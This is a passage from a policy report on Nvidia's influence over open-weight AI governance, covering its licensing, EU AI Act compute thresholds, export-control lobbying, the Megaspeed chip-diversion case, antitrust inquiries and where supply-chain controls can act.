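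Nvidia probably gave up little safety by switching to a permissive licence. Someone prepared to break the law will not worry about breaching a licence, and Nvidia could rarely have known what people did with the weights on their own machines. But the old term gave Nvidia a reason to ask hosting sites to remove "uncensored" versions of its models, which people openly publish, and it could have deterred businesses from building products on those versions. Under a permissive licence, Nvidia has to rely on the host's own rules or on the law.

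The old term also caused problems for well-meaning users. Safety researchers often remove a model's refusals to study what it can do. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so a company might have lost its rights without noticing. Lawyers tend to dislike licences that can end automatically over a vague phrase like "substantially similar".

The change, however, leaves Nvidia's safety framework somewhat out of date. Simkin and colleagues wrote it in 2025, before Nvidia adopted OpenMDW for its main language models, and they list licence terms that bar prohibited uses as one way to limit how people use a model. A revision would need to explain what, if anything, has replaced those terms.

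### Training computation and the EU's rules

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nemotron 3 Ultra probably falls below that level, but not by much. The six-operations rule counts roughly two operations for computing the model's prediction and four for working out how to improve it.

That rule puts Nemotron 3 Super at about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ with the rounded count of 12 billion active parameters in the conclusion of *Nemotron 3 Super*. Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, so its total is

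6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴

The next table applies the same rule to other open-weight models, using their developers' figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12.7 billion | 25 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 23% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
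| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 66% |

These estimates cover only the main training run, but the Act also counts work such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Ultra would cross the threshold if that work added about 50% more computation. Nvidia trained more than ten specialized "teacher" models that Ultra learned from, and it used other developers' models to write some of the training data. It is unclear how much computation this would add, or whether a regulator would count all of it. A successor with as many active parameters as Ultra would pass 10²⁵ after training on about 30 trillion tokens, a fifth more than Nvidia used for the much smaller Super.

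The EU AI Act's duties for developers, which it calls providers, have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Under its timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-source models are partly exempt from these duties.

| Duty | Most models | Open-source models without systemic risk | All models with systemic risk |
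|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and downstream developers | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Policy on EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for systemic risks, and steps to reduce them | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets others freely use, change and share the model. Nvidia can probably show this more easily with OpenMDW than with its old licence. The exemption may therefore have given companies another small reason to drop licence terms about guardrails.

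If Ultra is below the threshold, EU law does not require Nvidia to test whether the model could help with a biological or cyber attack. The same is true of the other models in the computation table, as long as their extra training was modest. Efficiency gains will make the threshold outdated, but the Commission can partly make up for this by designating a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. *Beyond the Binary* argues more broadly that current governance frameworks are poorly equipped for the risks of open-weight models.

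Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The list of signatories that August included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei and Alibaba were not on the list. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so signing would have committed Nvidia to little new safety testing at the time. It would commit Nvidia to much more if a Nemotron model crossed the systemic-risk threshold.

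## How vendors have influenced rules and industry practice

Nvidia's lobbying probably helped loosen US limits on chip sales to China in 2025. Its effect on policy toward open-weight models is harder to find, because officials already leaned toward Nvidia's position and many other groups wanted the same policy. Vendors also offer tests, document formats and licences for others to adopt, and they may influence other developers by example. Some of the document formats have spread widely, but there is no clear case of a developer tightening or loosening its safety practices because of a hardware vendor.

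### What Nvidia spends in Washington

Nvidia reported spending $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024. Its in-house team reported $4.97 million for 2025, nearly eight times as much, according to *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company had each been reporting about $10 million a year or more, though their lobbying covered a wider range of subjects.

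CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* gives a larger figure, $10 million, for Nvidia's campaign on China. It also reports that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, spoke with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Pritchard could not trace $3.7 million of the CBS total to the filings. Companies are supposed to include payments to outside lobbying firms in their own reports, so adding the firms' reports may count the same money twice, which might explain some of the gap.

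Estimates of lobbying spending in 2026 are also hard to reconcile. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that the two AI companies spent a record $3.17 million combined in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. But *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, puts the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 22% from the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, of which Nvidia spent roughly $3 million. Anthropic could have spent more than that only if OpenAI spent almost nothing, so the two counts probably treat outside lobbying firms differently.

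By either count, Nvidia faces well-funded companies that disagree with it about chip exports. It is also hard to tell from the totals what the money bought, because companies list the bills and issues they lobbied on but don't have to report how much they spent on each.

Nvidia has since expanded its lobbying operation. In August 2026 it formed a political action committee, which can collect employee donations and give them to candidates, according to *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC* (Tom's Hardware). With Democrats about to take over congressional committees, it also hired two bipartisan lobbying firms, BGR Group and Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, and a lawyer who specializes in congressional investigations, according to *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Builds Lobbying Army* (Scott, 2026).

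### Chip exports and location checks

The table lists the main disputes in which Nvidia took a public position.

| Proposal or rule | Nvidia's position | Result | Case for crediting Nvidia's lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide limits on chip exports (January 2025) | Opposed | The Trump administration dropped them in May 2025 | Moderate; many companies and governments objected |
| Licences for H20 chips sold to China (April 2025) | Opposed | Officials promised to grant licences in July 2025 | Strong |
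| Ban on selling H200 chips to China | Opposed | President Trump allowed sales in December 2025 | Strong |
| GAIN AI Act, giving American buyers priority | Opposed | Congress left it out of the December 2025 defense bill | Moderate; the White House also opposed it |
| Chip Security Act, requiring location checks | Opposed built-in controls, later offered optional tracking | Congress did not pass it in 2025 | Weak; most bills fail |
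| Restrictions on open-weight models (2026) | Opposed | No general ban by early December 2026 | Weak |

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier export limits. In July 2025, days after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump, the company announced that officials would let it sell the H20 in China again. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Five months later, Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

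In both cases the policy moved toward what Nvidia wanted, after personal appeals from its chief executive and despite national security objections. But Trump was also negotiating with China over trade and rare-earth minerals, and AMD got similar terms for its own chip despite playing a much smaller public role. The concessions were worth less than Nvidia had hoped because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules again.

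Vendors disagreed about export rules. The GAIN AI Act would have required chip sellers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China. Nvidia lobbied against the Act, which would have restricted its exports. Microsoft supported it, and Amazon reportedly did too. Both are Nvidia customers that rent out accelerators, and the Act would have given them priority over Chinese buyers.

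The Chip Security Act would have required exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia argued that controls built into chips would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. Nvidia also needed to reassure Chinese customers, because China's internet regulator had just questioned the company about possible backdoors in the H20. By December 2025, Nvidia had nevertheless built optional software that could show where customers' chips were.

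Nvidia expanded its own sales restrictions and chip tracking on November 30, 2026, the week Huang was due to testify in Congress, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. So Nvidia seems to object mainly to mandatory tracking and to controls it cannot switch off. The timing also suggests that political pressure can lead a chip vendor to voluntarily adopt measures it lobbied against as legal requirements.

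### Open models after July 2026

According to Prior (2026), in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*, officials considered restricting Americans' access to Chinese models, limiting distillation and putting export controls on model weights after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Treasury Department also raised the possibility of sanctioning Moonshot. Prior reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had been lobbying for tighter limits on open-weight releases, so lawmakers were hearing from both sides. Nvidia backed the July 24 letter and launched the Alliance three days later.

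On July 28 Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Senators Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, both Democrats. The Straits Times reported that he also met Lutnick, whose department was finishing a framework for reviewing the safety of the most advanced models. Nvidia would not comment on the meeting with Lutnick, but said Huang was in Washington to support American leadership in AI, "including in open source".

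Warner said afterwards, "I'm not sure this is a genie we can put back in the bottle." He cited the release of Chinese models such as Kimi and the growing number of American companies turning to open source. Both developments were visible before he met Huang, though Huang may still have persuaded him. Nvidia had also helped create the American shift by publishing models and paying others to do so. Its releases may have done more than its lobbying to make restrictions look impractical.

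Senator Elizabeth Warren invited Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in June to testify before the Senate Banking Committee. She complained that he "can't find even an hour" to answer questions in public. A company that meets senators privately can make its case without facing hostile questions or leaving a public record of what it asked for.

Warren got her hearing on December 3, after Huang had left and returned to his job as NVIDIA's chief executive. NVIDIA announced his resignation on November 12, so Greenwood and Cameron's Newsweek report later that month, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, called him the former chief executive. He returned in late November. Scott reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance personally intervened to bring him back, and on December 2 Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026) called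 him the chief executive. If the president helps choose who runs a company, the government may find it harder to regulate that company independently.

Between August and early December, the government acted against particular Chinese companies and against chip exports, but apparently imposed no general ban on open-weight models. In September three security agencies accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), and the November rule covered chips. American companies could evidently still use new Chinese models, since Scale AI's December safety tests compared Nemotron with recent models from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

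In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the safety framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework treats open-weight models differently, or whether Huang's meeting with Lutnick affected it.

Nvidia was also defending a policy that already existed. In 2024, under President Biden, the NTIA had recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged their development. Startups, universities and even Anthropic opposed a ban on Chinese models or saw value in open ones. According to a count cited by POGO, lawmakers had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. Most bills never become law, regardless of who lobbies against them. Nvidia may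 have helped prevent a hasty response in July, but the outcome would probably have been similar without Nvidia's involvement.

Better evidence would be a draft rule that officials changed after hearing from a vendor. No comparable case has come to light for open models. The H20 and H200 reversals come much closer, because Nvidia got officials to undo restrictions already in force.

### Tests and documents for others to adopt

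Model cards are the best example of a safety practice that began partly at a hardware vendor and spread through the industry. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, many of them at Google, proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Hugging Face later made them part of every model's page, and today OpenAI, Alibaba, Nvidia and thousands of smaller developers publish them.

Google's model card format was meant to encourage careful testing, but the format spread more easily than the testing did. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers usually filled in the section on training but often left out evaluation and limitations.

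IBM researchers proposed a document similar to the model card, called the FactSheet, in 2018, but it never became as common. Since 2022 Nvidia has promoted a longer card, Model Card++, which adds sections on bias, privacy, explainability and safety. There is little sign that other large developers have adopted it. The standard model card probably spread more because Hugging Face built it into its site than because it was a better format. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will be able to decide which formats the site supports.

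Vendors' testing tools have users outside the companies that maintain them. Red Hat, a software company that IBM owns, has connected Nvidia's garak to its own tools for evaluating models. But Leon Derczynski started garak as an independent project before joining Nvidia, so the company's backing does not explain all of its popularity. Moonshot, by contrast, tested Kimi K2 with Promptfoo, a startup's tool. Model Risk Bench is too new to judge by its adoption.

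A shared test is more likely to be widely adopted if no single seller controls it. MLCommons, an industry group, runs the MLPerf speed tests, in which Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google regularly compete. It also runs AILuminate, a safety test launched in December 2024 that uses about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard. Vendors have a reason to publish MLPerf results because fast scores help sell chips. A good safety grade may help sell a model, but it does little to sell chips that can run any model.

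Cryptographic signing is a case where influence is hard to tell from coincidence. Nvidia and Google helped develop a common method for signing models, which reached its first full version in April 2025. IBM signed its Granite 4.0 models that October. IBM might have followed its competitors' example, but it also had its own reasons to sign, since it sells to banks and governments that want proof of where software comes from.

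### Whether other developers followed by example

Nvidia seems to have followed other developers in changing its licences. Alibaba and Google were already using Apache 2.0 when Nvidia moved Nemotron to a permissive licence, so its switch cannot have prompted theirs. If many other developers now adopt OpenMDW, Nvidia's choice will be a plausible reason, because Nvidia is the most prominent company to have used the licence.

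Nvidia was also late to publish a safety framework, following the example of closed-model developers and governments. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise to publish such frameworks, and Nvidia later joined the commitment.

DeepSeek is a more likely influence than Nvidia on OpenAI's decision to return to open-weight models, although the return is sometimes taken as a sign of a general shift that Nvidia helped lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was attracting enormous attention, that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August with more thorough misuse tests than Nvidia has reported for any Nemotron model, and neither DeepSeek's nor Nvidia's influence explains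 that testing.

In July 2025, while Nvidia was increasing its open-model releases, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open source. Nvidia's example was evidently not enough to keep Meta, one of the largest American open-model developers, on the same course.

Light testing is even harder to trace to one company. Before Nvidia released any model of similar size, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published capable models without reporting tests for biological or cyber misuse, so they did not need Nvidia's example. There is also no evidence that Nvidia's framework led either company to test more.

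Nvidia's influence should be strongest among the developers it funds or works with, such as Mistral and Reflection AI. If Nvidia published misuse tests and several members of the Nemotron Coalition soon began to publish the same ones, while unconnected developers did not, that would be good evidence of influence.

### Megaspeed

Some proposals for regulating AI through suppliers depend on vendors knowing who uses their chips. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is a major test of how well Nvidia does this. It reportedly agreed to deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

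The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the two departments confirmed in November 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). They announced no charges. Since February 2025, Singapore has been conducting its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron.

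On this timeline, Nvidia acted quickly once investigators asked for records. But the investigators had been suspicious since 2024, and Nvidia apparently kept selling to Megaspeed until mid-2025.

What happened after the ban is disputed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. The explanations Nvidia has given over time are hard to reconcile with each other.

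| Date | What Nvidia told reporters or officials | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | Its inventory checks had found every chip where it should be, and US officials had told it that it need not cut off Megaspeed | Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June |
| December 2025 | It had found missing hardware in other warehouses | It did not give a number |
| About August 2026 | It had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity | The ban was by then more than a year old |
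| November 2026 | It had banned all sales in June 2025, and Commerce had since allowed it to send parts | Trade records show large imports after the ban, and Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner |

Bloomberg also found that Nvidia told US officials Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually had. At about $45,000 each, the average price of the November 2025 imports, 50,000 chips would be worth more than $2 billion, though many of the uncounted ones were probably older and cheaper. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

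These findings do not prove that Nvidia broke the law or that the chips reached China. Nvidia sells many of its accelerators to server makers, which sell the finished servers to the final customer, so Nvidia may have had poor records of where the chips went. The November shipment could have come from a partner that ignored the ban or was filling an older order. Those explanations would clear Nvidia of deliberate wrongdoing, but they would mean that Nvidia's ban did not stop a known customer from getting its newest chips.

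Nvidia's contacts with investigators raise a different concern. In August 2025, Teter emailed Commerce Department agents who were investigating Megaspeed, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior official in charge of chip export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet Teter. Kessler told the agents to handle the case strictly by the book, according to a New York Times report summarized in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). Teter also called Kessler that summer to ask whether his bureau had been involved in Singapore's detention of Megaspeed's chief executive.

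The Commerce Department later stopped its work on the case at the Justice Department's request. Some officials thought Teter's contact could taint the investigation, but the two departments describe the transfer as a normal step after the June inspection. The criminal case continued, whatever the purpose of the emails, and so did the political dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, and in December Lutnick faced questions about Nvidia's sales to China, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

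### Other diversion cases

Megaspeed is one of several cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China. The alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion in sales and used dummy servers to fool inspectors. If that allegation is correct, a vendor could inspect a warehouse, count the machines, and still not notice that servers were missing. Prosecutors did not accuse Nvidia in either case.

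Reporters have found further gaps. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) described purchases by institutions under US restrictions. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that both companies had Chinese owners. Chinese ownership of an American company does not by itself make a sale illegal, but a supplier needs to know about it to judge who might use the chips.

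Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Court cases and news reports had made that position untenable by the December 2026 hearing, where he acknowledged the smuggling.

Other suppliers have failed in similar ways. In 2024 analysts found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator, although US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese customer, Sophgo. TSMC had the design in its own factory but did not identify the real customer in time. It stopped supplying Sophgo and notified the US government.

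### The antitrust investigation

Under President Biden, the Justice Department began investigating Nvidia's business practices. Officials are examining its acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan. They also want to know whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to harm rivals. French authorities are conducting a separate antitrust investigation.

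The US Justice Department is also looking at Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives without buying the company, and officials want to know whether it chose that structure to avoid a merger review. Nvidia replied that the arrangement supports innovation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*.

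None of these inquiries has produced a public finding against Nvidia. Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026) reported, citing Semafor's sources, that a prosecution did not seem to be under consideration on November 12. Still, the antitrust questions matter for proposals to make Nvidia check its customers. The Megaspeed case suggests that Nvidia might refuse too few customers, but a vendor with the power to refuse dangerous buyers could also use it against buyers who try AMD's chips. The antitrust investigation concerns that possibility.

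### How banks became gatekeepers

Banking is an example of how hard it is to make sellers check their customers. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, and banks challenged it in court. In 1998 regulators proposed a "know your customer" rule, then withdrew it after about 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile. The attacks of September 11, 2001 shifted political opinion, and within weeks Congress passed the Patriot Act, which led to rules requiring every bank to verify the identity of new customers.

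Because a legal duty was not enough, regulators also got regular access to banks' records and could impose penalties that shareholders noticed. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion in 2012 after it failed to stop drug traffickers from laundering money. In 2024, more than twenty years after the Patriot Act, TD Bank pleaded guilty to similar failures and paid about $3 billion, and a regulator capped the size of its US retail business. The cap may have hurt more than the fine, because it limited future growth. Prosecutors said TD had held down its compliance budget even as its risks grew.

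The penalties for illegal chip exports may be too small to deter vendors. US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a sale. A vendor with a 75% gross margin gains $75 million from an illegal sale of $100 million and risks a fine of up to $200 million, so even the maximum fine outweighs the gain only if the chance of paying it is above 37.5%. Actual penalties can be much lower. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for selling Huawei $1.1 billion of hard drives, about 27% of the sales. That was more than twice Seagate's estimated profit on them, but a vendor with Nvidia's margins would keep most of its profit after a fine of the same percentage, even if the government caught every sale. Criminal charges or a ban on exporting would be a stronger deterrent.

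Large banks have been able to bear the cost of compliance. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a US Government Accountability Office study of 11 banks, found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took less than 1% of operating expenses at each of the three largest banks and about 2% at each of the three smallest. For Nvidia, 1% of operating expenses would be about $92 million a quarter, or less than 0.1% of its revenue. Compliance would take a larger share of a small cloud provider's expenses, as it does at small banks.

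Some banks also closed the accounts of charities, money-transfer companies and people from countries they considered risky, because turning away a whole group was cheaper than checking each member. Chip vendors under similar pressure might stop selling to small companies in Malaysia or Brazil, including many with no connection to China.

The checks also failed to stop most money laundering. Europol estimated in 2017 that only about a tenth of suspicious-transaction reports in Europe led to further investigation. Banks often file reports to protect themselves, so investigators receive more than they can read. The system does make laundering slower and more expensive, and it gives investigators records to follow once they have a suspect. Chip vendors could probably provide similar records at modest cost, but banks began to do so reliably only after regulators could inspect their files and punish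 them for ignoring suspicious activity.

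## What can be controlled at each stage of the supply chain

Training a capable open-weight model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks, but running the finished model can take only one. Suppliers can therefore control much more before a developer publishes the weights than afterward. As of early December 2026, US federal law mostly controlled who could get the chips. It did not require a safety test before a developer published weights, and it did not generally restrict weights that were already public.

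### How much hardware each step needs

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An accelerator like Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well below its peak speed. With 1,000 of them, the training would take

1.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 4.5 million seconds

or about 52 days. Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, would keep the same machines busy for about 191 days. With newer accelerators, a developer would need fewer.

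An order of a thousand accelerators is too small for Nvidia to pick out by its size. At $45,000 each, the average price in Megaspeed's November 2025 shipment, they would cost $45 million, or about 0.04% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the October 2026 quarter.

For running a model, the main limit is memory. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte accelerators needed to hold them |
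|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 275 gigabytes | 4, half of a typical server |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | 18, in three servers |

A model needs more memory than this when it runs. With NVFP4's scaling factors, Nemotron 3 Super takes about 68 gigabytes. The model also stores intermediate results for the text it is processing. A conventional model with 60 layers might store 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, or about 0.25 megabytes. A 100,000-token document would then need about 25 gigabytes, and 60 gigabytes of weights would no longer fit on the same accelerator. Nemotron 3 Super needs less because most of its layers keep a fixed-size summary. A company serving many users at once needs much more, which is one reason Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3 even though 18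 could hold the weights.

A supplier that refuses a developer 1,000 accelerators for two months may delay or prevent a model, but refusing someone a single accelerator achieves very little because they can get one from many other sources. The table shows the effect of refusal at each stage of the supply chain.

| Stage | Who could act | What they can see | US federal law in early December 2026 | How control is lost |
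|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Chip and server makers | Buyer, quantity, delivery address | Licences for Chinese companies and some countries | Resale, smuggling, front companies |
| Cloud rental for training | Cloud providers | Customer, number of chips, hours | Licences for overseas data centers with large Chinese customers | Smaller rentals, chips from other countries |
| Review before release | Developers, government testers | The model itself | Voluntary review of closed models | Publication |
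| Model hosting | Download sites, cloud providers | Files, uploader, number of downloads | No duty to test | Copies on other sites |
| Cloud rental for use | Cloud providers | Customer, machines, sometimes the content | Same licences as for training | Moving to another provider |
| Private machines | The owner | Outsiders see almost nothing | Ordinary criminal law | Nobody else had control |

### Selling chips

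When a chip vendor makes a sale, it can assess the buyer but not the model, which usually doesn't exist yet. US export controls also depend on who the buyer is. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced accelerators to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, reminded exporters of this in May.

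In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Officials now consider these sales case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. None of these rules depends on how a developer tests its models, so a careless developer in Paris or California can buy as many accelerators as it can afford.

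Vendors don't know where many of their chips go after the first sale. The Chip Security Act, which proposes location checks, was still moving through Congress when Chatham House described it in spring 2026. Even a perfect location check would show that a chip was in Malaysia, for example, but not who was renting it.

### Renting computers for training

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent many of the accelerators it was not allowed to buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces this to a 2009 Commerce Department opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. The department confirmed this in 2014. When the department began planning to restrict remote access through countries such as Thailand and Singapore, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly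 target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported doubts about whether the department had the authority to do so.

The Commerce Department released its rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. The announcement from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" throughout, as an executive order requires.

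The rule gets around the 2009 opinion by regulating the chips instead of the rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export advanced accelerators, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows they are going to a data center that will supply a significant volume of computing to certain customers. These customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China. The rule covers data centers anywhere because it depends on where the customer is based, although Johnson described it as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

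Exporters and data centers have to investigate their customers, including whether people in the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. A Singaporean startup with a Chinese minority investor would therefore need closer scrutiny, although the investment alone does not seem to trigger the licence requirement. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese developer shouldn't be able to avoid it by renting through a reseller.

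Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800, so roughly 758 of them reach the limit. A GB300 scores about 60,000, so about 200 reach it.

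If a Chinese developer rented 750 H100s from a data center with no other Chinese customers, the data center would stay below the limit. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, those chips could do as much computation as Nemotron 3 Super's training in about 69 days. A run ten times as large would need 7,500 H100s for the same period, which would put the data center far above the limit. The rule can therefore obstruct the largest training runs, but a developer could still rent enough chips to train a model like Super.

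Each provider has its own limit, so a developer could split a large training run between providers, though this would be awkward. Data centers count as one if they are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Accelerators working on the same model have to exchange results constantly, and slow connections between sites would leave many of them idle.

The rule also applies when a data center changes customers. If a data center imports accelerators for Thai banks and later rents a large number to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centers that already had such customers when the rule was published have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat only to companies that plan to buy more American chips.

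The Commerce Department also added a license requirement for exporting advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Microsoft data center in Malaysia could therefore receive chips without this license but would still be subject to the limit on Chinese customers.

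Several kinds of access remain open:

- A data center in the United States seems to be outside the new control, because putting chips there involves no export.
- Developers from countries without an arms embargo can rent any amount, including developers that publish untested models.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt. A data center may have trouble confirming that a customer uses its accelerators only for that.
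- The rule does not cover data centers that run entirely on Chinese-designed chips made without American technology.

The rule also treats developers that publish their weights the same as those that keep them private. It can slow the training of Chinese open-weight models, but it gives developers no reason to test such models.

Parts of the rule may change. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the limit. The firm also thinks the department's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal can be contested.

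### Review before release

Before publication, a reviewer can test the finished weights while the developer still controls every copy. This is the last stage at which the developer can respond to a bad result by withholding the model from everyone.

The US government built its pre-release review process for closed models. Companies can voluntarily submit these models, and officials review them under agreed security terms, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework is unpublished, but Axios reports that, under its text, it cannot be read as restricting open models after their release.

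That wording presumably lets a developer submit an open-weight model for testing before release. Nvidia, for example, could submit Nemotron 4 Super before publishing it in early 2027. But the framework would give Nvidia little reason to do so, since companies mostly take part to stay on good terms with the government, which has already said it supports open models.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends making access to the American market conditional on tests for cyber abilities, biological weapons and loss of human control. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory reviews should be backed by a ban on models that fail them. It quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who makes the familiar objection that weights spread around the world within minutes and a ban would stop only legitimate users.

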